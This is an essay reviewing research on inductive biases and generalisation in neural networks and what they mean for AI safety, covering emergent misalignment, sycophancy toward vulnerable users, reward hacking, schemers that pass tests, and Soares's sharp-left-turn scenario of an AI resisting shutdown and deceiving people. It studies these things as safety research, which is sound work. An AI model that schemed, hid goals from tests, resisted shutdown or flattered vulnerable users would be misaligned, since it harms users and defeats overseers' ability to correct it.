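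Another experiment fits less well with the view of the model as a neutral operating system. The researchers wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get an easy probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected how the model completed the user's message, even though the Assistant was not supposed to be writing it.

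Marks and colleagues also argue that deep learning is probably biased towards reusing mechanisms it has already learned. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. The comparison makes the claim plausible, but only the studies of features support it directly. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no characters to draw on.

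The essay mostly explains results that people already knew. Its explanation fits the recorder solos rather awkwardly, since there is no obvious reason to take odd musical taste as a sign of malice, and it would have fitted the opposite result at least as well. A better test is to change the characters in the pretraining data and see whether the Assistant changes. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, which found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) extends this by inserting short reflections from a chosen character throughout the pretraining text and later attaching the assistant to that character.

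The hypothesis could become less accurate if developers greatly increase reinforcement learning, because models will have more opportunity to learn new ways of pursuing goals that depend little on any character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this happening during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but this was only their impression.

### Does safety training hold up under reinforcement learning?

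Eshuijs and colleagues give the clearest evidence on model size. They trained 11 instruction-following models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to advice that suited them in the short term but harmed them later. The other half rated advice roughly as a sensible person would. The models could distinguish the two groups by descriptions of the users or by how the users wrote.

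The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users than the other users. They then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size. A value of +1 would mean that the larger of any two models always had the larger gap, and −1 that it always had the smaller one.

| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 |
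| General advice | Encouraging a first harmful act | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches and more harmful in the other two roles. The researchers changed one feature of the settings at a time and traced the reversal to details such as whether the model played a therapist and whether it had to infer a user's vulnerability. A plausible explanation is that larger models are better both at recognising danger when the role suggests it and at noticing what a particular user wants to hear.

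Existing safety tests would not have predicted these results. Of seven benchmarks, only the one that measures sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) helped much with prediction, and mainly in the general advice setting. A discrimination benchmark was misleading as a general guide, because models that scored as safer on it did less harm as life coaches but more harm when they answered political questions.

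The kind of training also mattered. The models learned only from their own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. A model that almost never gives a harmful answer is rarely rewarded for one, just as the toy learner that began by working carefully usually continued to do so. This protection disappeared when the researchers trained the models on answers from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had seen a similar pattern: safety training made little difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers that had already been written, but it reduced the misalignment when they rewarded o3-mini for its own bad answers.

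The models are small and mostly old, and another language model played the users. With only 11 models, it is also hard to separate the effect of size from that of general ability, which rises with size. But the reversal is large enough to show that the same larger models can be safer than smaller ones in some settings and more dangerous in others.

### Predicting goals from the order of training

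Most of this work explains generalisation after it has happened, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict it. They used small image-processing networks in mazes. This setup is very different from a language model, but its simplicity let them train hundreds of agents and vary the training systematically.

Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with two objects, often ones they had never seen, and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were surprisingly consistent. When the researchers used some of an agent's choices to give every object a score, the scores correctly predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

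Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of what Hubinger had asserted. The agents also kept goals from the first stage through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded those goals. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a method they call latent policy gradients. They describe an agent by a few numbers for how much it values each feature, and simulate how training would change those numbers to earn more reward. A simplified example with invented figures shows why the order matters. Suppose an agent reliably pursues an object once the values it places on the object's colour and shape add up to 4, and training raises both values equally until they do.

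| Value of | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second stage, red already supplies half the value the agent needs, so the diamond shape gains only 1 point instead of 2. This agent would choose a black cross over a black diamond, even though its most recent training rewarded diamonds. If the stages had been reversed, it would have chosen the diamond.

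The full method predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence that had not been used to fit it. The researchers knew in advance that colour and shape were the features to track in the mazes. Anyone applying the method to a language model would first have to find out which features to track, and there may be far too many to list.

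## Is reasoning about inductive biases in advance too unintuitive to help?

*Evidence Sets* concedes that its own method, thinking in advance about the inductive biases of superintelligent agents, looks "very unintuitive", because it is unclear how the machine-learning literature would help anyone understand agents able to "tweak themselves". Other sceptics point out how often neural networks have surprised experts. Some doubt that a bias towards smooth functions has much to do with a trait like honesty, and others expect AI to generalise in a new way once it becomes capable enough. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

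### Agents that change themselves

A commenter couldn't tell what the sentence about tweaking meant. SGD consists of small changes, so an agent that could tweak itself sounded like any agent that can learn. The author replied that he was imagining an agent that is told about its biases and then tries to correct them. It couldn't change itself arbitrarily, because it would have to remain competitive and robust, but it could go against a bias wherever possible, until knowing about the bias was of little use. He added that he might have a "wrong and weird" conception of superintelligence.

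One reply is that an agent's wish to change itself also comes from training. Suppose a developer tells two agents that they tend to flatter users. An agent that values honesty will try to stop, while one that values approval may see no reason to. Each agent judges its flattery by values it learned in training, so inductive biases still influence how it changes.

Nate Soares of MIRI observes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire themselves to enjoy food only as a means to having descendants, although natural selection gave them their appetites for roughly that reason. He expects other minds to be similar. If he is right, an agent would correct its mistaken beliefs but keep its goals, so the biases that shaped those goals would still matter.

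The reply is weaker on how far an agent would change. If an agent halved one of its biases each time it revised itself, less than a thousandth of the bias would remain after ten revisions. A researcher who had measured only the original bias would make a very bad prediction, and would do much better knowing that the agent treated the bias as a fault. So researchers would need to study what models would change about themselves. They could start now by telling an agent about one of its biases and letting it write training data to correct the bias.

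The agent might not get the result it wanted. If it fine-tuned itself on examples of better behaviour, it would face the same problem as any developer and might produce a side effect as unwelcome as emergent misalignment. It could escape the biases researchers have studied by designing a successor that learns differently, but it would then need to understand the new method's biases.

In a footnote, the author also doubted that scaling would lead to agents at all, so self-modifying agents seemed to have little to do with the scaling hypothesis. Developers now build agents from scaled-up language models, and AI has begun to help design new models. The author's main doubt therefore matters more than he had reason to think in 2021, although none of this is evidence that agents can rewrite their own biases.

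### The record of prediction

Double descent, grokking and emergent misalignment all surprised researchers. But these may just be the cases that everybody remembers, so systematic tests of theories are better evidence.

Many theories of generalisation come with a measure, a number that researchers calculate from a trained network without using new data. The measure is supposed to predict the generalisation gap, which is the network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Some measures are norms, which describe how large the parameters are. Others describe sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

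*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested about 40 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. The study varied seven settings, including width, depth and the optimiser, and checked whether networks that scored higher on a measure also had a larger generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did worse than guessing, tending to rank the networks in the wrong order. Measures based on sharpness did best overall.

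The same study showed how a measure could look good by accident. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that detected only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed, would have a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap. Its score would drop to 0.11 if they changed one setting at a time and averaged the results.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to judging measures by their average performance in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). A measure can do well on average and still be wrong every time someone makes a network deeper, and a theory with that flaw has not explained generalisation. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each by its worst result. None did better than chance, because for every measure there was some change to the training setup whose effect it always got backwards.

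Most of the measures reliably predicted what happens when the training set grows. Norms were best at predicting the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All the measures had trouble predicting the effects of width and depth, which is a serious weakness for predicting what larger models will do.

One reason for these failures is that a measure may track a side effect of training. For example, if a straight line separates two classes of points, multiplying all its weights by ten makes their norm ten times as large, but the line stays where it was and makes the same mistakes. Small norms might therefore accompany good generalisation under one training method and have no connection with it under another.

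Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found an extreme case. They trained an image classifier on different amounts of data and calculated its path norm, a well-regarded measure. With SGD, the norm began at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, it was around 0.1 and went up and down. When they cut Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten, the norm jumped to 100,000 or more, but the network's error on new images barely changed.

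Such measures also have a mathematical limit. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in overparameterised settings, no formula that uses only the training data and the trained model can estimate the error accurately for every learning method and every kind of data.

The coloured-shapes example shows why. Suppose a network trained on blue discs and red squares has learned to sort by colour. It will get every red disc right if the true classes depend on colour, and every one wrong if they depend on shape. The training data and the network are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same estimate, which must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

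Gastpar and colleagues' proof still allows accurate formulas for a particular learning method on a particular kind of data, and they suggest that researchers look for these. The result counts against a universal theory of generalisation, but it supports studying inductive biases, because it implies that a good theory must account for the learner's biases and whether they suit the data.

#### A bound that passed

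Zhang and Louis report a success of this more limited kind. Their preferred bound uses the probability that a network with random parameters fits all the training labels, so they can calculate the bound without training a network. It comes from the same line of research as the claim that simple functions take up more parameter space.

To see why this probability is informative, imagine revealing the training labels one at a time. Suppose that random networks which fit all the labels so far get the next one right 95% of the time. Their chance of fitting 10,000 labels is then

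$$0.95^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{-223}$$

Working backwards from this probability gives an error of about 5%. If the labels came from coin flips, the probability would be $0.5^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-3{,}010}$, and the error would be 50%. The actual bound adds small corrections to this calculation.

The bound correctly ranked three collections of images by difficulty. It also tracked how quickly the error fell with more data, and it changed smoothly as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. *Evidence Sets* had cited the two large comparisons of measures as a reason to doubt that explanations based on random networks would survive stricter tests. The explanation behind this bound has now survived some, but Louis helped develop the bound, so an independent test would be more convincing.

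The bound is seriously limited for safety research because it can't reflect a change of optimiser, and because Zhang and Louis calculate it with Gaussian processes, which leave out feature learning. Feature learning is the process by which a network learns which aspects of its input to use, and it is a large part of what language models do.

Some predictions more relevant to safety have also succeeded. Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation prompting passed its main test, the one with Alice and Bob, and Brown and Young's method predicted the preferences of agents trained in new sequences. In both cases, the researchers had already experimented on very similar systems and knew which traits to track. The record therefore gives some support to predictions about the next experiment in a series, but very little to predictions about a kind of system that nobody has built.

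### From smoothness to honesty

Even if researchers had a perfect theory of which functions are simple for a network, they would still have to work out whether an honest model computes a simpler function than a dishonest one, and nobody knows how to define honesty in those terms.

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is a research agenda, posted online, on which ways of behaving language models learn by default when several would achieve a similar loss. A commenter wrote that research on inductive bias usually works at a much lower level than ideas like scheming, and asked whether the author was using "inductive bias" as a metaphor or believed that researchers could express scheming in low-level terms.

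The author agreed that the gap exists and said this is why the agenda avoids the term and uses "generalization propensities" instead. The agenda proposes to measure these propensities directly by training a model on something narrow and then testing it for a broader trait. The author thought a science of these propensities would have to be consistent with theories of simpler phenomena but also go well beyond them.

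*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views changed less on questions further in meaning from the training conversations, but the fine-tuning still affected their results on a test of gender bias. The researchers didn't need a theory of simplicity to find this pattern. The pattern also suggests that distance in meaning only partly predicts where fine-tuning will have effects.

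A more pessimistic remark comes from a discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. A commenter gave a version of the counting argument for scheming, and one of the two computer scientists replied that it was speculative but plausible. He thought it very difficult to reason about such subtle biases without close analogies to current systems or theoretical models. He also thought that predictions about them were more likely than not "pretty off-base".

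He then made some predictions of his own. For example, he argued that an agent with a suitable short-term goal can learn over many episodes of training how to score well, while a schemer has to work this out by reasoning from its long-term goal, usually within a single episode. He expected the first agent to achieve a lower loss because it can learn from more data. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the same kind of subtle bias as the commenter's, so his warning applies equally to both.

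His warning made an exception for close analogies to current systems, and researchers now have some. The efficiency and stability that Turner and colleagues measured are low-level quantities, yet they helped explain why training on bad medical advice tended to produce general harmfulness, a trait people can describe in ordinary language.

Turner and colleagues could take these measurements because they had built both a narrowly harmful model and a generally harmful one. To do the same for scheming, researchers would need a schemer and an aligned model that scored equally well in training. They could deliberately train a model to scheme, but a schemer that arose by itself might represent its goal quite differently.

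Another approach starts from the trait. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method for suppressing unwanted concepts in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning. Models trained this way learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, even though the researchers had not altered the training data. So researchers can influence how a network generalises by acting on a concept at roughly the level of "malice", provided they can find it first.

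These experiments make it seem more feasible in principle to connect general inductive biases to a model's specific traits. But researchers have done so for only a few traits, and each one required experiments. No one has derived a conclusion about honesty from a general preference for simple functions.

### Would a more capable AI generalise differently?

Soares gives a more radical reason for doubt. He predicts a "sharp left turn", which the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines as a scenario where an AI's abilities generalise across many domains during training but its earlier alignment does not.

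In his illustration, a company trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues goals the operators describe in English, allows certain characters to remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields far outside its training, and starts to resist shutdown and deceive people when that is useful.

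Soares expects this because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as many practical tasks teach the same arithmetic. A system that has learned some of these lessons will tend to learn the rest. Its goals have no similar tendency to move towards the ones its developers intended, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Avoiding shutdown is also useful for almost any goal, so better reasoning would tend to weaken any habit of accepting shutdown.

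He supports this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured apes with instincts for food and sex because those apes left more descendants. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they kept the instincts and invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

If Soares is right, the biases that researchers measure in today's models will be a poor guide to the goals of much more capable ones. However, he is also reasoning about inductive biases in advance. He assumes that training strongly favours certain ways of thinking but doesn't favour any particular goals as strongly. A reader who finds such reasoning too unintuitive to trust shouldn't put much trust in his argument either.

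His prediction is also hard to test. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as significant evidence against it. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He also says he might reconsider if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient.

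#### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, who also wrote against counting arguments, answered that humanity's leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals lose everything they learned when they die, but human culture let people pass some of it on. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

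AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training billions of short-lived learners and discarding what each one learned. Pope concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI.

A commenter asked why human abilities leapt again once enough modern humans lived together, and suspected that the answer had more to do with general facts about human intelligence than with the mechanism Pope described. That is possible, but showing that the same facts hold for AI would take a separate argument.

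Pope also expected alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He listed eight methods and eleven recent advances in capability, including a better optimiser and new architectures, and predicted that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. He made an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. He was more worried about AI systems that keep refining their own training data, since the feedback could lead them away from human values.

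Unlike the comparison with evolution, this prediction is easy to test. As Pope suggested, anyone with the resources could take one of the 88 pairs, apply the advance, and check whether the alignment method still worked.

In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, the model's good behaviour in conversation did not extend to its work as an agent, which resembles what Soares fears. But there was no sudden leap in ability, and the researchers could observe the failure and prevent most of it. The evidence so far suggests that alignment training can generalise unevenly, which is much less severe than collapsing all at once.

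In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. If people check an AI's work as it moves into new fields, they can correct its goals as well as its mistakes. An AI that learns alone will discover many of its false beliefs when its plans fail, but it may never encounter anything that corrects its goals. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, but on this account the relevance of today's findings depends partly on how much autonomy developers choose to give their systems.

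#### A theory's first real use

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares gives a reason for pessimism that does not depend on evolution. AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of how minds work, he writes, but most now train enormous networks without understanding them. If scientists really understood these networks, he says, they could write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained AI does, and they could find strange failures by reasoning before anyone ran into them. Nanda and colleagues came close to the first of these for a tiny network that does modular addition, but doing the same for language models is much harder.

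Soares thinks a theory that explained all the laboratory data might still fail the first time people relied on it for something important. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, but it would not guide a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The signs of its limits were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Similarly, an AI that really could seize power might be in a situation unlike any that researchers had been able to stage.

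The errors in Newton's theory grow gradually with speed. For a satellite in low orbit, Newton's formula gets the momentum wrong by less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, the true momentum is about 15% higher than the formula gives. Experiments at intermediate speeds would show the error growing, and tests on a series of increasingly capable models might show a theory of generalisation failing in the same way. Such tests wouldn't help if the theory failed all at once, or if the models hid the failure. Soares accepts that Newton's theory is good enough for putting a satellite into orbit, and takes this as a reason to give the first powerful AI limited tasks.

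A commenter disputed the idea that AI became less of a science when researchers had working systems to study. The commenter said the Wright brothers began with the accepted aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong, and gathered their own data. They solved the problem of control once their gliders were good enough for them to work on it.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws on the history of the steam engine, where engineers needed a scientific understanding of their machines to prevent disasters. He hopes singular learning theory can help provide that understanding for AI by relating training data to the structures that form inside a model. In both histories, people learned a great deal from existing machines and could recover from their failures. Soares fears that people might not be able to recover from failures with AI.

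### Reasoning in advance and running experiments

The doubt described in *Evidence Sets* was about "a-priori thinking", but the paper proposed collecting experimental results, and someone could reject a-priori thinking and still use that method. Surprises such as double descent are evidence against predicting from theory alone, but experimenters discovered them, so they give no reason to distrust experiments. The gap between smoothness and honesty is likewise a problem only for someone who wants to derive one from the other. A researcher can instead fine-tune a model and test whether it lies.

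Self-modification and the sharp left turn are more serious concerns, because they would make future systems unlike any that researchers can study today. Both would weaken conclusions from experiments as well as theory. More experiments on present models could only partly address these concerns.

Experimenters also need to reason about inductive biases in advance, especially when studying scheming. When a schemer and an aligned model would pass the same tests, experimenters have to estimate the odds of each by reasoning about which one training was more likely to produce.

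## What can this study add to other safety methods?

A developer who understood a network's inductive biases could use that knowledge to design the training process, choose the training data, and argue that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. But developers already test their models, and interpretability researchers already try to work out what happens inside networks. Research on inductive biases has to add something these methods don't provide, and enough to justify the effort.

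### What testing leaves open

Behavioural tests need fairly few resources and no theory of learning, and they examine the actual model that a developer plans to release. However, they can't distinguish between two models that behave differently only in situations the tests don't cover.

Suppose an aligned model passes each test 99% of the time and a carelessly harmful one passes 50% of the time. If the tests are independent, Bayes' rule implies that ten passes in a row multiply the odds in favour of the aligned model by more than 900. But if the alternative is a schemer that also passes 99% of the time, even a thousand passes would leave the odds where they were before testing. Those earlier odds depend on what training tends to produce.

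Nobody can yet quantify those odds for scheming. For simpler failures, knowing about inductive biases already helps testers choose which tests to run. For example, Tan and colleagues took the models trained on insecure code that was supposedly for a security class, and brought out leftover misalignment by mentioning such a class in the prompt. A tester who didn't know that training can tie a trait to its context would have had little reason to try that prompt.

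Research on inductive biases needs testing just as much. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by testing fine-tuned models, and could not have learned its strength from theory alone.

### The warning from probing

Interpretability might distinguish a schemer from an aligned model, because two models that behave alike could still work differently inside. But it examines one model at a time, after the developer has paid to train it. A well-supported claim about inductive biases would also cover models nobody has trained yet.

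Interpretability can also mislead, as researchers found with probing, a once popular technique. They feed sentences to a language model, record its internal activity, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each sentence from that activity. If the probe succeeds, they conclude that the model represents the property. Such results had suggested that the language model BERT analyses grammar in much the same stages as a traditional language-processing program.

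Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, checked this kind of conclusion by removing the grammar from the training text. They pretrained several 125-million-parameter versions of RoBERTa. One version was trained on ordinary books and Wikipedia articles. Another was trained on the same sentences with the words shuffled so that none kept its original place. A third was trained on words drawn at random according to how common they are, so the words in a "sentence" were unrelated.

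The researchers then trained probes to predict which word each word in a normal sentence depends on, as "old" depends on "dog" in "the old dog slept". They also tested the model without a probe, by hiding a verb and checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Guessing would score 50%.

| Pretraining text | Probe accuracy | Correct verb form |
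|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled sentences | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 80.1% | 65.4% |

The verb test shows that the model trained on random words had learned very little grammar, and on another set of sentences it did no better than chance. The probe, however, indicated that this model had learned most of the grammar that the ordinary model had. The probe's result was likely too high because the researchers had to train the probe on correctly parsed sentences, nearly 40,000 in this case, and it could learn some grammar from them.

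The same study suggests that a good benchmark score after fine-tuning can be poor evidence of what a model learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning on ordinary text, the model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the ordinary model, and it came within five points even on a test designed to require word order. It had apparently learned what it needed during fine-tuning.

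*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found that the shuffled models kept some information about natural word order. Language models process a long word as several pieces, and shuffling whole words leaves each word's pieces together. Sentence length provided further information about order. The probes may therefore have detected traces of real order, but information about which positions are next to each other falls far short of grammar.

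A tool for detecting scheming could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it flags 95% of schemers, and its makers believe it flags only 5% of aligned models. If training produces a schemer 1% of the time, a flagged model has about a 16% chance of being one. If training produces a schemer half the time, the chance is 95%. So the developer needs to know something about inductive biases to interpret a flag. And if the tool really flags 80% of aligned models, because it responds to something that all capable models have, a flag is almost no evidence of scheming in either case.

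Sinha and colleagues discovered the problem because they had control models, trained in the usual way on text that could not have taught them much grammar. Anyone who claims to detect scheming should have controls too. These would be much harder to make, because nobody knows what training data would guarantee that a model isn't a schemer. Finding out would itself be research on inductive biases.

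Research on inductive biases would in turn need interpretability. Researchers would have to look inside the models to check a prediction about how often training produces schemers, because behaviour alone can't reveal schemers that behave well.

### Biases a developer can and can't change

The evidence-set method suggests treating strong biases as fixed constraints and weak ones as adjustable. For example, a safety plan is likely to fail if it assumes that a network will ignore predictive patterns that people can't see. The developer has to plan around the network's bias toward using these patterns or make a substantial change, such as adversarial training. A small change to the training can reverse a weak bias.

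A bias can only be called strong relative to the changes to training that someone has tried. Emergent misalignment looks strong to a developer who varies only the step size, and that developer might give up on ordinary fine-tuning without knowing that inoculation prompting is an easy remedy. A useful list of biases would therefore record which changes to training affect each bias and how hard those changes are to make.

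Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the optimiser more controllable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes their project, which uses an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. It is hard to predict which solution training will reach with today's optimisers. Energy Conserving Descent should visit solutions according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict the outcome and change how likely each solution is. The researchers plan to test whether they can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones".

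That aim assumes that aligned solutions are the more complex ones. *You Are What You Eat* also argued this but didn't measure it. The distribution would also be over parameter settings, so a developer would still have to find out which settings produce an aligned model. But if the optimiser works at a realistic scale, it would remove a large source of uncertainty, the difference between what SGD does and what the theory of random sampling describes.

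### Choosing the data

Hoogland thinks data matter more than the architecture or the optimiser. He points out that one architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. He may be understating the architecture's influence, given how much Teney and colleagues changed by adjusting activation curves, but data are easier for a developer to change.

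He also observes that most alignment methods are standard training methods with different data. Reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model when the reward comes from automatically checked answers to mathematics problems, and a more agreeable assistant when it comes from people's preferences. In his view, alignment in practice means choosing the right data, so researchers need to be able to predict what a change in the data will do.

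His group approaches this with a quantity called the susceptibility, which measures how quickly some property of the model changes as the mix of training data changes. In an invented example, a model flatters the user in 12% of its answers, and each added percentage point of blunt book reviews in its training data lowers this by 2 points. Adding half a point of reviews should then reduce flattery to 11%. For ten added points, the same calculation gives −8%, which is impossible, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes. Hoogland hopes a few correction terms will extend the prediction to large changes, as they often do in physics, but admits this would take some luck.

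The long-term goal is what Hoogland calls patterning. Physicists can sometimes start from the properties they want in a material and work out how to make it. Similarly, Hoogland would like to choose the values and abilities he wants in a model and then work out what training data would produce them.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls a similar goal a "data distribution compiler". The Institute knows of no earlier work on such a compiler. It also wants a theory of what happens when developers mix kinds of data, since training on a mixture may produce a behaviour that no single kind produces alone.

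The order of the training data may also matter, as it did for Brown and Young's agents in their mazes. The Institute proposes to measure this by dividing the data into parts, training a model on each of several random orders of the parts, and comparing how the models behave at the end. It calls the variation between them curriculum variance. Ten parts have 3,628,800 possible orders. Training on a few dozen of these would give a reasonable estimate of the variance but would probably not find the best order, so developers would need a theory of why order matters to find it.

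Inoculation prompting is a small example of this approach that already works, since adding a line of text changes which traits a model learns from its training examples. Training data might even help against scheming, although a successful schemer and an aligned model would give the same answers to every training example. The descriptions of AI that Tice and others added to pretraining data presumably changed which kind of assistant later training could most easily produce, even though they didn't test the assistant on anything. Whether this would affect scheming in a capable model is unknown.

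### From tested to untested situations

A developer who releases a model has to argue that it will keep behaving well in situations that no test covered. The most direct way to support this claim is to test the model on a fair sample of situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) work out the limits of this approach in *Alignment via Generalization*.

It is difficult to put what people want into a single training objective. A self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting its position on wide, empty roads slightly better, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. One approach replaces the single objective with a large collection of requirements, such as stopping at stop signs or avoiding obstacles. Each requirement has its own kind of example, its own measure of loss between 0 and 1, and a limit on the average loss. Once the car imitates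 people well enough to meet that limit, further gains in imitation can't make up for hitting an obstacle.

Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation, namely whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on will also meet others from the same collection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this can be answered for a finished model by testing it on fresh requirements. Suppose a developer wants to reject any model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of the requirements, and accepts a 5% risk of passing such a model. It is enough to draw 600 requirements at random, test the model on 35 new examples of each, and accept it only if it passes all 600.

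This result holds for any model, whatever its architecture or training, so it needs no theory of inductive bias. But the developer must fix the model before testing it and draw the requirements from the full collection, independently of one another. The guarantee covers only that collection, so the model may fail every time in a kind of situation that nobody thought to include. To lower the tolerated share of failures from 1% to one in a million, the developer would need about six million requirements. A schemer that could tell a test from real use would behave well on every test example, so the sample would not represent its behavior after release.

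Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a way of training a model to meet many requirements at once. The procedure goes through these steps:

1. Give every training requirement the same weight.
2. Train a model on the weighted mixture.
3. Test it on fresh examples, and raise the weight of the requirements on which it did worst.
4. Repeat the training and testing many times, keeping every model.
5. When the system has to act, choose one of these models at random.

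They prove that the combined system will, with high probability, meet every requirement in the training set. The proof assumes that some single model could meet nearly all the requirements by some margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best possible result for that round's weights. These are strong assumptions. Even if they hold with a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds to give 95% confidence that the system meets 100 requirements. Each round includes training a model, though fewer rounds may be enough in practice. The guarantee also applies to the average over all the models, so one of them could still behave badly.

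The paper leaves open when a learner that meets the training requirements will also meet new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that the answer must depend on the learner as well as the requirements, and that existing measures of complexity are usually too loose to explain how modern networks generalise. A theory of inductive bias would be useful here because it could justify expecting good behaviour on requirements outside the collection, which sampling can never do.

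A reasonable safety argument would use several methods. Sampled tests could cover the situations that developers can list, and interpretability could check whether the model works the way they think it does. Claims about inductive bias would have to cover whatever those methods miss, and for now these claims are the weakest part of the argument.

### Who is working on it

The UK AI Security Institute lists many open questions about inductive bias in its agenda, and several are specific enough for an experiment:

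- Which choices of optimiser and architecture do most to favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour?
- How much does a model's behaviour outside its training data depend on its random starting parameters?
- Can the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory predict when a model will become more or less honest during training?
- How fast do models lose their safety training during later fine-tuning, and can anyone prove an upper limit?
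- In reinforcement learning, is there a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal, and at what scale does that sign appear?

The last question assumes that models have hidden goals that researchers could detect with a single number, which researchers have not settled. The question about starting parameters is much easier to answer, at least for small models, because it mainly requires training the same model many times.

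The Institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and supported 60 projects in the first round. Of the three projects described in the announcement, only Silverstein and Ganguli's work on optimisers is directly about inductive bias. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports four further Canadian projects, which receive $165,000 each for a year. They draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. The Institute had planned to open another round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

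Timaeus, where Hoogland works, is a research organisation dedicated to singular learning theory. According to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 in grants to it in January 2025.

#### The steam engine

Hoogland justifies the programme by comparing AI with the steam engine. Engineers improved early engines by trial and error, and higher pressures gave better performance. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended wrought-iron boilers instead of cast-iron ones, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. It also asked for research into how engines would behave as pressures rose. Over the following decades, physicists developed thermodynamics, which explained why hotter engines did more work, and later a theory of when materials suddenly fail.

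Hoogland finds a modern counterpart for each of the committee's remedies. Better iron corresponds to models that are easier to interpret, safety valves to guardrails, and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous abilities. Scaling laws are like early measurements of gases, which were accurate but unexplained. He expects that tests alone will eventually not be enough, and that AI will need a theory comparable to thermodynamics.

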